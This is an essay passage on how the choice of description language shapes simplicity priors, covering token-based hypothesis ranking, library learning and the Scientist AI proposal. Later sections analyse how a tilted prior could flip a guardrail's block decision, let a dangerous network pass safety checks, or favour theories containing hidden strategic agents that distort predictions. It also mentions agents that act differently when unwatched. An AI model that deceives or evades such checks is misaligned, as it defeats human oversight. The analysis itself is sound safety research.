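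With a shared tokenizer, the same hypothesis can also have a much lower prior in one human language than in another. Lesci and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Aleksandar Petrov and others that typical multilingual tokenizers tend to use more tokens for languages with less training text. If a translation takes 1.5 times as many tokens as the English original, two hypotheses of 20 and 30 tokens become 30 and 45. At one bit per token, the odds favoring the shorter one rise from 1,024:1 to 32,768:1. Janeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by building a separate tokenizer for each language, which brought English to about 5.0 characters per token and Spanish to 5.1.

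### Ranking GPT-4's guesses by length

In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens in hypotheses written by a language model. They used Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one small grid of coloured cells into another. The solver sees a few examples and has to apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-4 proposed six rules for a puzzle, each with an overall description in English and descriptions of what happens to individual objects.

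Each hypothesis h gets a simplicity score that depends on its number of tokens, L(h):

$$\text{Simplicity}(h) = 1 - \frac{L(h) - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Here $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths on the list. The program multiplies this score by the fraction of cells that the hypothesis gets right in the examples, then rescales the products into weights that add up to 1. To predict a cell of the new grid, it adds up the weights of the hypotheses that favour each colour.

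If length scores run linearly from 1 for the shortest hypothesis to 0 for the longest, three hypotheses of 20, 30 and 40 tokens score 1, 0.5 and 0. The longest gets no weight, however well it fits. If GPT-4 then adds a useless fourth hypothesis of 80 tokens, the first three score 1, 0.83 and 0.67, so the 40-token hypothesis is no longer ruled out. With only two hypotheses, the longer one always scores 0, even if it is longer by a single token.

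At one bit per token, a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the 20-token hypothesis over the 40-token one by about a million to 1, whether or not the fourth hypothesis is on the list. Under Barber and colleagues' formula, the odds are 1.5 to 1 once the fourth is included. One advantage of their formula is that the scores stay the same if a translation lengthens every hypothesis by the same factor.

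The published weights don't quite match the formula, because none is zero. The lowest is 0.021 in one test and 0.008 in another. Barber and colleagues call the formula "clipped", so their program may have set a minimum weight slightly above zero.

They compared their method with Bayesian model averaging, which gave the same hypotheses equal priors and calculated a likelihood from the number of wrong cells. These are the percentages of cells that each method predicted correctly:

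| Test | Length-based score | Equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting columns, 6 hypotheses | 64% | 48% |
| Moving a shape to the centre, 6 hypotheses | 100% | 100% |
| Shifting columns, 20 hypotheses | 60% | 64% |

A grid has 25 cells, so the length-based score was ahead by four cells in the first test and behind by one in the third. Three tests are too few to show that either method is better. Even a clear difference would not have shown that length was the reason, because one method also uses the fraction of correct cells while the other uses a proper likelihood. Barber and colleagues leave statistical tests, and experiments that separate simplicity from accuracy, to future work.

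In the second test, three of the six hypotheses fit the examples equally well, so each has a weight of 0.198 under equal priors. The length-based score gives them weights of 0.265, 0.135 and 0.021, so length alone favours the first over the third by almost 13 to 1. The hypothesis that the shape rotates fits worst of the six, but it gets 0.183, nearly nine times the weight of the third.

The score also doesn't clearly measure how simple the rules are. The lowest-ranked rule, "Objects repositioned into central '+' shape", is shorter than the top-ranked one, "Objects moved from original location to grid center, maintaining pattern". The count also includes the descriptions of individual objects, so a hypothesis can lose most of its weight because GPT-4 described more objects or wrote longer descriptions.

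Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to tokenization, the prompt and the measure of accuracy. They also note that no scoring method can select a rule that GPT-4 failed to propose. In the column puzzle, none of the hypotheses fully captured the true rule.

### When a model is the judge

Asking a model to rate hypotheses avoids the automatic penalty for each token, but the ratings may also be biased by length. Janeiro and colleagues cite three studies, the latest from 2026, for the finding that models acting as judges are biased towards verbosity and style. A bias towards verbosity is the opposite of a simplicity prior, so a hypothesis padded with detail could be rated above a shorter one that would beat it on token count. But they cite these studies as evidence about judging models' answers, so the effect on rival scientific hypotheses is an inference.

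Judges have other biases that could matter more than length. Janeiro and colleagues also mention preferences for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own output. Self-preference would be a problem if a model rated its own hypotheses alongside a human's. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* checks for position bias by presenting each pair of sentences in both orders and counting how often the model picks the same sentence. It compares prompted answers with summed log-probabilities only for models that pick the same sentence in both orders more than 60% of the time.

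Wagner and Abend recommend asking models for explicit probabilities, because the question is then about the event rather than a string of words. They concede that these probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that claims a model rates as 80% likely don't turn out true about 80% of the time, but they cite evidence that token probabilities are even worse. They also argue that better training can fix poor estimates, whereas token probabilities measure the wrong thing.

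If a model's training text covers the evidence for a theory, the probability it states will also reflect that evidence. Using that probability as a prior and multiplying it by a likelihood for the same evidence would count the evidence twice. Token counts avoid this double counting when the wording is fixed, but summed log-probabilities do not, because people write more often about theories that have succeeded.

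## Can the language be learned instead of chosen?

A program can learn a description language from problems it has already solved, by giving short names to the ideas that their solutions share. The starting language then matters little for ideas that many of the solutions use, but it matters as much as before for ideas that none of them use.

In Bayesian terms, learning the language means having a prior over languages as well as over theories. Solved problems shift weight towards the languages in which their solutions are short, much as separate sequences shift weight between universal machines in Young's hierarchy. For the symbolic regression priors, training on published equations set the penalty for each operator. The methods in this section, known as library learning, also create new operators.

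### When a name pays for itself

A library is a set of named program fragments. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies library learning to descriptions of events, gives the quantity to minimise as

$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library})$$

where the sum runs over the solved problems. Suppose a fragment takes 30 bits to write out and its name would take 5. Putting it in the library costs 30 bits once, and each use then saves 25. With one use, naming the fragment raises the total from 30 bits to 35. With two uses, it lowers the total from 60 bits to 40, and with ten, from 300 to 80.

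A new name also makes the other symbols slightly longer. If a language has 31 symbols of equal length, adding one more lengthens each by about 0.046 bits. With 1,000 other symbols in the solutions, this adds 46 bits, so the name reduces the total length only if it is used at least four times.

In the earlier exclusive-or example, a theory's length included its own definitions. Here the fragment's definition counts toward the library's length instead, so a theory that contains the fragment once becomes 25 bits shorter, while a rival without it stays the same length. This multiplies the prior odds in favor of the first theory by about 33 million, a bigger change than the 15-bit shift between theories A and B.

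### How DreamCoder builds a language

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learns a library in repeated cycles of three phases. In the first, "wake", it tries to solve a set of problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, given a few example inputs and outputs. It lists possible programs, starting with those a neural network ranks as most promising, and keeps up to five solutions to each problem.

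In the second phase, "abstraction", DreamCoder rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for fragments that they share. It adds to its language the fragments that most reduce the total description length, until no addition reduces it further. Rewriting can reveal shared fragments that are hard to see in the original solutions. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. After rewriting, both contain a fragment that applies a given function to each element, which programmers call "map". This example has about $10^{14}$ possible rewrites, which DreamCoder stores compactly instead of listing one by one.

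In the third phase, "dreaming", the neural network trains on solved problems and on random programs built from the new library. The next cycle searches with the new library functions, so it can reach solutions that were previously too long to find. On list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program calls five library functions, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the starting primitives, the program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

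DreamCoder was tested in eight domains, including text editing, drawing, building towers of toy blocks and physics. In text editing, it learned from 128 problems and was tested on 108 others from a programming competition. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of the test problems within ten minutes. Afterwards, it solved 79.6%. Both the neural network and the library contributed to this gain. In drawing and tower building, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while no alternative, including a version that couldn't extend its library, solved more than 60%.

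To test DreamCoder on physics, Ellis and colleagues took 60 laws and mathematical identities from students' revision sheets and generated numerical data from each. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and a few general list operations, such as map. After eight cycles it had found 93% of the laws and identities. It first learned vector operations, such as sums and inner products, and then a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

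DreamCoder recovered much of the vocabulary of physics without being given it, which is some evidence that this vocabulary suits the laws and isn't just a habit of physicists. But its problems came from revision sheets, which list laws that physicists already express in this vocabulary, so the choice of problems favoured it.

### Language models as library builders

Later systems use language models for parts of this work. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) describes one of them, LILO, as an extension of DreamCoder in which a language model helps propose programs. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cycle to mathematical proofs. The system starts with no lemmas and tries to prove training theorems, splitting the hard ones into smaller steps. It then groups similar steps, uses a language model to propose a general lemma for each group, and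 keeps the lemmas it can prove. The library stays below 100 lemmas because the system drops those it rarely uses.

DreamProver, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as its language model, solved 181 of 303 test problems in number theory, inequalities and combinatorics. Hilbert, which also splits theorems into steps but doesn't keep lemmas from one problem to the next, solved 136 with the same model. *VeriBase* (2026) extends library learning to software verification, where a library needs both code and theorems about how that code behaves.

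A system can get better results without having learned a useful language. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined two earlier systems based on language models, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, and found that they hardly ever reused what they had stored. The improvements seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a later analysis of LEGO-Prover, found no clear evidence of effective reuse, or of better performance for the same amount of computation. In the 30-bit example, an entry used only once makes the total description longer.

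DreamProver selects lemmas by how often it uses them and how closely they resemble the steps it has collected. Unlike DreamCoder, it doesn't count bits, so its library doesn't give theories prior probabilities, though it may be useful for finding proofs.

### When the next problems are different

A name that saved bits on past problems saves bits on future ones only if their solutions use the fragment it names. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people share DreamCoder's assumption that future problems will resemble past ones. Sixty people built black-and-white patterns from simple shapes and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later use.

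For half of the participants, each new pattern extended an earlier one. Their most popular helpers were about as useful over the whole series as those of a DreamCoder-style model, which chose whatever best compressed the patterns so far. The other participants saw patterns in groups of four, with a hidden part shared within each group. Their most popular helpers compressed the whole series better than those of the DreamCoder-style model or the language model GPT-5.2. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people anticipate which parts they will need, but the team has not yet built a model that does this.

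A scientific language learned from the past has the same weakness. If it has a short name for inverse-square laws because they worked before, a new inverse-square law gets a higher prior even in a field where forces behave differently. To cancel a 25-bit advantage, the data would have to be about 33 million times as probable under the rival law as under the inverse-square law.

### Which primitives do people use?

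Researchers can also infer human languages of thought from data. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people, who had to work out the meaning of an invented word, "wudsy". Each person went through 25 sets of coloured shapes, judging which shapes in each set were wudsy and then seeing the right answers. The concepts ranged from "blue" to "exactly one other element is blue".

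For each candidate set of primitives, the researchers built a Bayesian learner that gave shorter rules a higher prior, and fitted the weights of its primitives to people's answers. Each concept had two series of examples, so they could fit a learner to one and test its predictions on the other. These are some results for concepts that need only logical connectives. A score closer to zero is better:

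| Primitives | Score on test series | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, if and only if | −16,297 | 88% |
| and, or, not, if and only if | −16,305 | 88% |
| and, or, not | −16,427 | 87% |
| "not both" only | −16,816 | 84% |
| "neither" only | −16,860 | 85% |

All five sets can express the same concepts, so they differ only in which concepts have short descriptions. The two single-connective sets scored clearly worse than the richest one, but the differences among the first three rows weren't statistically significant. A learner with the richest set and no preference for short rules scored only −19,122, which is good evidence that people prefer rules that are short in some language.

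The small advantage of "if and only if" came mostly from concepts that need its negation, exclusive or. People may therefore have such a primitive, although the 1961 experiment on six rules seemed to be evidence against it. Across all 108 concepts, the best set of primitives also included "for all", "there exists" and "at most one". Adding primitives for statements about properties, such as "there is a colour that...", made the predictions worse in every combination tested.

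Piantadosi and colleagues chose the concepts and the candidate sets of primitives by hand, and they note that adults may have learned some of their primitives in childhood. Their method finds the language that best predicts human guesses, but true theories may not be short in that language.

### Simplicity from counting hypotheses

A hierarchical prior can favour simple theories without measuring the length of any description. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* suggests dividing probability evenly among high-level theories, then dividing each theory's share among its specific versions. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, has a version for each set of planetary orbits it allows. Suppose one theory has 4 versions and another has 1,024. Each theory gets a probability of 1/2, so each version of the first gets 1/8 and each version of the second gets 1/2,048. A version of the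 simpler theory therefore starts out 256 times as probable as a version of the other, an advantage of 8 bits. Flexible models lose marginal likelihood for the same reason, because they spread their probability over more possibilities.

This approach is appealing because the preference for simplicity follows from treating theories equally, but it is hard to decide what counts as one theory. If we treat the second theory as 256 theories with 4 versions each, every version of every theory gets the same probability and the 8 bits disappear. They also disappear if we treat both theories as parts of a larger one and divide its probability evenly among all 1,028 versions. The essay asks whether the astronomies of Ptolemy and Copernicus are two theories or two forms of the theory that planets move in circles. Its author guesses that reasonable answers would still constrain our conclusions a lot,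 but isn't sure.

The essay favors measuring a theory's simplicity by counting what the theory posits, because program length depends on an arbitrary language. One commenter replies that we could build a universal machine whose programs consist of initial conditions and laws of change. Theories with simple initial conditions and laws would then have short programs, so choosing what to count may amount to choosing a machine.

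### The prior over languages needs a language too

DreamCoder's prior over libraries is based on description length, so it depends on the starting primitives. We could put a prior over the primitives too, but we would have to write that prior in some language, and this regress has no natural end. The first choice may matter less, though, when the description length it adds is spread over many tasks.

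Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, give an argument that limits how much the choice of machine matters when many data strings share a representation. They call a program S a representation if it can reproduce each of the strings from a short description. The total length is the length of S plus the lengths of all the descriptions. Suppose machine V can imitate machine U with an interpreter u. Then u followed by S on V gives every string the same description length as S on U. Switching from U to V therefore raises the lowest possible total length by at most the length of u, however many strings there are. With 1,000 strings and a 300-bit interpreter, that is at most 0.3 bits per string. If each string were described separately, the switch could add up to 300 bits to each.

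But this limits only the total number of bits, and two learners can have similar totals and different languages. Suppose the prior over languages favours language A over language B by 40 bits. If solutions are on average one bit shorter in B, 1,000 tasks favour B by 1,000 bits, and the prior's 40 bits hardly matter. If every solution has the same length in both languages, the tasks don't change the 40-bit preference for A. The two languages may still give very different lengths to a new theory whose central idea appears in none of the tasks.

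For example, suppose all the tasks concern emeralds examined before time t. A learner that starts with "green" and one that starts with "grue" can describe them with descriptions of the same length. Neither can shorten its descriptions by defining the other's predicate, so more tasks of this kind don't bring their languages any closer.

The starting language also affects which solutions a program can find, and the program can learn only from the solutions it finds. DreamCoder rediscovered map and other standard operations from a few primitives of the 1959 programming language Lisp, but this took about five days on 64 processors. Ellis and colleagues think that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and prefer to build in useful operations. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that even a very simplified version of the problem of choosing the best single helper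 is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. Practical systems have to take shortcuts, so two of them may learn different libraries from the same tasks.

Someone also has to choose the tasks. In the 30-bit example, a fragment that occurs in only one task would get a name if that task appeared on the list twice. But a list of tasks is easier to inspect and argue about than a universal machine.

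### Theories that no data can separate

Learning a language can change the odds between observationally equivalent theories, because it changes their priors. In the earlier example, theory X was 5 bits shorter than its rival Y in one language and 3 bits longer in the other. Now suppose that, after learning from unrelated tasks, both languages add a 5-bit name for a 30-bit fragment that appears once in X and never in Y. X becomes 25 bits shorter in both languages, so it is now shorter than Y by 30 bits in the first and 22 in the second. People who started with different languages now both favor X, although no observation distinguishes it from Y.

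Their agreement is evidence for X only if the unobservable parts of the world resemble the parts the tasks were about. That assumption may be reasonable, but no data can test it for X and Y.

Often a learned name doesn't help choose between two theories, because both use it. The version of general relativity with angels contains Einstein's equations, so a short name for anything in those equations shortens both theories equally. Everett's and Bohm's theories likewise share the Schrödinger equation. A learned language might even favour Bohm's theory, since so much of physics uses particles with definite positions. For Lorentz and Einstein, the result could depend on the date of the tasks the language is learned from. A library learned from the physics of 1900 would probably have short names for "at rest" and "simultaneous", which Lorentz's theory uses.

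The same thing can happen when an AI infers what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that describing a person as maximising a reward takes only a few bits more or less than describing them as minimising its negative. DreamCoder's library for lists contains a function that finds the largest element, so a language learned from such problems might give the maximiser the shorter description. The maximiser would usually be the right answer, but the preference for it would come from the list problems rather than from evidence about the person.

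## How far could the language tilt an AI world model?

The choice of language could reverse a safety decision if the theories that fit the data give different answers about whether an action is harmful. It would hardly affect predictions that have already been tested many times against data. The proposed Scientist AI would have to handle both cases.

### A prior "in some chosen language"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a February 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes the Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals of their own. Its world model generates causal theories that explain the observations and weights them by posterior probability. Its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions. The theories consist of logical statements in natural or formal language,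 and a simplicity prior favors those that are shorter "in some chosen language".

The proposal leaves open both the choice of language and whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories. It avoids one problem with language models' scores, because the network is meant to report the probability that a statement is true rather than the probability that somebody would write it. But this applies only to the answers, and someone still has to choose a code to measure the lengths of the theories.

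*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a more mathematical paper from July 2026, treats theories as programs that determine the truth of statements about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The prior, P₀, must give every causal model a positive probability and should be "broad and epistemically neutral". The paper's example is a prior that favours short descriptions. Most text enters the data only as a record that somebody wrote it, so a claim that the Earth is flat counts as evidence about its author.

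The paper calls the network honest if it reports the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest answer can still be wrong, and the paper lists a bad prior among the possible reasons. It doesn't cover the case where someone designs the prior to steer the system towards harm.

It also assumes that the network will interpret statements as people intend them. The argument is that a deviant meaning would take extra bits to describe and would fit badly with paraphrases, translations and measurements. One proposed test is to paraphrase or translate a question and check that the answer stays the same. This is a good test of how the network interprets questions, but a system could pass it even if the length of every theory were measured in a tilted language. The argument about extra bits also depends on the description language. An interpretation of "harm" that matches the intended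 one in every past case, but not in new ones, resembles "grue", and in some languages it would be shorter than the intended one.

### One posterior for each prior

According to the 2025 proposal, every query has a "unique correct probability (according to the world model)". A given prior and data determine a single posterior, and only that posterior optimizes the training objective. Uniqueness matters for safety because, if several answers were equally good, the network could give whichever one served a hidden goal. The designers also want to exclude questions with contradictory conditions, because a condition with probability zero makes the conditional probability ratio 0/0, and any answer would then satisfy the training objective.

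An arbitrary language doesn't undermine this argument, because the designers fix the language before training and the network can't change it. But the posterior is unique only for a given prior, and a different language gives a different prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* stresses that more computing power brings the network closer to the correct probability, but two Scientist AIs with different languages would approach different probabilities.

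The guarantees in the later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the same limitation. One relies on consequence-invariance, which roughly means that the network treats alike any futures that the prior doesn't distinguish. In one example, a position moves one step left or right at a time, and any published prediction between 25% and 75% makes itself come true. If the prior is symmetric, a consequence-invariant network can't pull the position towards a target on the right without pulling equally hard towards the mirror-image target on the left. If rightward movement has a shorter description in the chosen language, the prior is no longer symmetric, and consequence-invariance no longer rules out a stronger pull to one side. The paper acknowledges that it provides neutrality only up to "the evenness of the prior".

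The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous network. A network counts as dangerous if using it, with safety checks in place, raises the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. But those odds come from the posterior. If a tilted prior makes the posterior probability of a hazard too low, the measured danger also falls, and a network that reproduces the error can pass as safe. The theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, which the paper treats as a separate question.

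### A guardrail with two theories

One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks what another AI proposes to do. It estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Averaging over theories helps here because a system that settled on one theory might pick one that predicts no harm, even though an equally good theory predicts a disaster.

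Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. The first puts the chance of harm from an action at 50%, and the second puts it at 0.1%. If the language makes the first theory b bits longer than the second, the estimate is

$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{0.5 \times 2^{-b} + 0.001}{2^{-b} + 1}$$

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail decides as follows:

| Extra bits for the first theory | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
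|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Block |
| 5 | 1.6% | Block |
| 6 | 0.87% | Allow |
| 10 | 0.15% | Allow |

A shift of about 5.8 bits is enough to change the decision, well below the 15-bit shift between theories A and B. Averaging over both theories gives little protection once the language has made one of their weights tiny.

The choice of language can't move the estimate below 0.1% or above 50%, because the estimate is an average of numbers within that range. If the chance of harm is below 1% under every theory that fits the data, or above 1% under every one, the decision is the same in any language.

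The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses a relative rule. It withholds a prediction when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their level if the prediction were withheld. Suppose the chance of harm from withholding is 0.1% under both theories, and keep the earlier numbers for releasing. With equal priors, releasing multiplies the odds of harm by 334. With 10 bits against the first theory, it multiplies them by 1.5. A rule that allows up to a tenfold increase in the odds would again give opposite decisions under the two priors.

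The relative rule prevents one kind of error. Suppose the first theory predicts a 50% chance of harm and the second predicts 0.1%, regardless of what the system does. Releasing the prediction then doesn't change the chance of harm under either theory, so the choice of language affects the estimate of the background danger but not the decision.

### Which questions are most exposed?

The choice of language matters least for questions on which the theories have already made many conflicting predictions. In the guardrail example, a harmful outcome is 500 times as probable under the first theory as under the second, so observing one gives about 9 bits of evidence for the first theory. A harmless outcome is about twice as probable under the second theory, so it gives about 1 bit of evidence for the second. Two harmful outcomes would outweigh a 10-bit prior against the first theory, and ten harmless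 ones would cancel a 10-bit prior in favour of it. For actions that people have tried hundreds of times, the language hardly matters, as the error bounds for Solomonoff induction suggest.

Observations usually provide less evidence when the theories disagree about a rare event. If the two theories put the chance of harm at 1% and 0.1%, each harmless outcome provides only 0.013 bits of evidence, and it takes about 770 of them to cancel a 10-bit advantage. A harmful outcome would provide more evidence, but waiting for one is too dangerous if the harm is a catastrophe.

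With new kinds of event, the learner also has to decide which past events are relevant. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, so that what the network has learned carries over. This requirement is reasonable, and shared mechanisms are how engineers can predict the load on an unbuilt bridge. But "green before time t and blue afterwards" can also be written as a single mechanism that applies to all emeralds, so the requirement doesn't determine which mechanism the learner should expect.

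Beliefs about hidden causes are even more vulnerable to the choice of language. According to the paper, people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs are unobservable, and the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability. If two theories about an agent's intentions predict the same behaviour in every situation, the odds between them will always stay at their prior value. If the theories differ only about what the agent would do when nobody is watching, evidence could distinguish them, but perhaps only after the agent has had a chance to act unwatched.

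Counterfactual questions are exposed to the choice of language for a similar reason, and the 2025 proposal relies on them for safety. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, it suggests asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence on the world, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. But if people then use the answer, the situation in the question never occurs. That is harmless for tomorrow's weather, which doesn't depend on the forecast. It matters more for an election, where two theories might agree about what voters do after seeing a forecast but disagree about what they would have done without it.

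A small example from the 2026 paper shows that the prior can completely decide such a question. In one causal model, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in another the pounds determine the kilograms. No data can separate these models, but they give different answers to the question of what the mass in kilograms would be if somebody set the mass in pounds to 200. The second model gives about 91, while the first leaves the kilograms unchanged. Most people would call this a bad question, but a system that handles causes in this way has to answer it from the prior.

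A tilted prior can also reduce the chance of finding the evidence that would correct it. A guardrail that wrongly blocks a kind of action prevents the observations that would show the action is safe, much as an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior never deviates from its policy. The same problem can affect the choice of experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes choosing experiments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about theories. With equal priors, an experiment that would perfectly separate the two theories yields 1 bit of information on average. With 10 bits against the first theory, the same experiment yields 0.011 bits on average, about 90 times less, so the system would probably recommend a different experiment.

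### Theories that contain strategic reasoners

In 2016 Paul Christiano described another way a universal prior could produce misleading predictions. A short program might simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve, and these beings might work out that someone is using their output to make predictions. They could match the data until a prediction mattered to them, then alter that prediction to suit their aims.

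The 2025 proposal cites Christiano on theories with hidden goals and gives two reasons to expect them to do badly. Adding an agent to a theory takes extra bits, and even 10 bits make the theory 1,024 times less probable. The agent's planning would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions, so the theory would fit the data less well. The paper adds that this threat needs more research.

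The first reason works best against a theory that consists of an honest theory plus an agent, which will be longer than the honest theory in most languages. Christiano's beings are part of a different program, and whether that program is longer than the honest theory depends on the reference machine. The second reason depends less on the language, since simulating a whole world takes a lot of computation on any ordinary computer. But it relies on the network being too weak to handle such theories. Under the proposal, more computing power is supposed to bring the network closer to the exact posterior, which has no penalty for running time unless someone builds one into the prior.

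The theorem in the 2026 paper covers only networks that give a hidden malicious agent more weight than the posterior does, so it doesn't settle the question either. If the posterior gives the agent too much weight, a network that matches the posterior will too.

### Would ordinary languages agree?

Few designers would deliberately choose a rigged machine, so the practical question is how much ordinary languages differ. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) relies on ordinary languages being similar enough for its purpose. Its measure of catastrophe compares the value of the outcome of deploying an AI with two reference values. The first is the value of the world's future if nobody deploys the AI. The second is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, defined using the simplest probability distribution over sequences of world states.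 The closer the outcome's value is to the second, the more catastrophic the outcome.

To measure simplicity, Marklund and colleagues use an idealised version of Python without imported packages, and remark that the exact version doesn't matter much for their discussion. This is because any very simple distribution would do. Their examples are a distribution that makes all states equally probable and one that always gives the same easily described state. Both would probably be short in other everyday programming languages too. But if a language had a very short name for a flourishing human world, the two reference values could be so close together that a robot that broke a vase would seem to have caused a catastrophe.

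A Scientist AI needs much closer agreement because it has to compare theories of similar length, and in the guardrail example 6 bits are enough to change the decision. In the study of the universe's expansion, reasonable changes to the operators and variables altered the odds against the Friedmann equation by a factor of up to 85, or 6.4 bits. That figure comes from one comparison of two formulas. Theories about the effects of an AI's actions would be far longer and harder to write down, so their lengths might differ by more across languages, though much of the difference would cancel if the theories shared most of their content.

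### Checking more than one language

The easiest precaution is to publish the language. For a formal language, this means listing the primitives and the code that turns symbols into bits. If the theories are in English and a language model determines their lengths, the designers would also have to publish the model and its tokenizer. Outsiders could then recalculate the odds in other languages, as they can for the Friedmann equation, because Bartlett and colleagues published their operators and scoring rule. However, publication doesn't remove the tilt, and the network's effective prior may differ from the published one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects limited computing power to favour theories that need little computation, so that the network would give more weight to chemistry than to quantum physics for large molecules, although the chemical theories are less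 general.

Running the system in several languages would reveal some of the tilt, but the long-term plan is to train the network from scratch, so testing five languages could require five full training runs. Another method needs less computation: sample theories in one language, calculate their lengths in another, and double a theory's weight for each bit by which the second language shortens it. This fails if the sample leaves out the theories that the second language favours. In the guardrail example, when the first theory has a 10-bit disadvantage, it appears about once in every 1,025 draws, so a sample of 1,000 draws has a 38% chance of missing it. With a 20-bit disadvantage, it would appear about once in a million draws on average.

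To reduce the risk of overlooking a good theory, the proposal suggests that the designers could give the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would also help here, because they could then calculate each theory's length in every language, whether or not the network would have sampled it. They would also need to repeat the training in the same language with different random starting points, since two runs can disagree simply because one search missed something.

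Researchers have compared description languages on small problems, such as formulas for cosmic inflation and strings of a few bits, and the results only partly matched across languages. As of 2025, the proposed methods for sampling theories had worked only on specialised theories with short descriptions, so they were not ready to compare languages at the scale of a full world model. The 2026 paper leaves even the paraphrase and translation tests to future work.

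If the languages disagree, the system could report a range, such as "between 0.15% and 25%". As long as a fixed rule determines the range, a hidden goal couldn't influence the answer. The range has to be separate from the confidence intervals in the 2025 proposal, which measure how far the network may be from its own posterior. Such an interval could be very narrow around 0.15% even if another language leads to 25%.

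The range depends on which languages are on the list. If every universal machine is included, the range covers almost everything from 0.1% to 50% and adds nothing to the theories' own predictions. One could instead assume that reasonable languages shift the odds by at most a certain number of bits. In the guardrail example, which starts at 0.15%, allowing a 5-bit shift raises the upper end of the range to 1.6%, enough to block the action. But the 5-bit limit needs a justification, and translation constants would probably give a limit of hundreds of bits even for minimal languages, which is far too large to be useful.

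The strictest policy is to block an action if the estimated chance of harm exceeds the threshold under any language on the list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends a similar policy for vague safety rules, in which the guardrail blocks an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible reading. Such a policy also blocks more harmless actions. If using each of ten languages alone would block 2% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, using all ten would block about 18%. If the languages led to similar errors, the policy would block fewer harmless actions, but the languages would also be less useful as checks on one another.

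This policy needs a safe option to fall back on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that withholding a prediction is the conservative choice, and notes that other cases need a separate analysis. Suppose the system must decide whether to release a warning about a medicine. One theory predicts that the medicine will harm patients who keep taking it, and the other that the warning will harm patients by making them stop. If one language favours the first theory and another favours the second, no choice is cautious under both theories. Someone would have to weigh the two harms, or find an experiment that distinguishes the theories before deciding.
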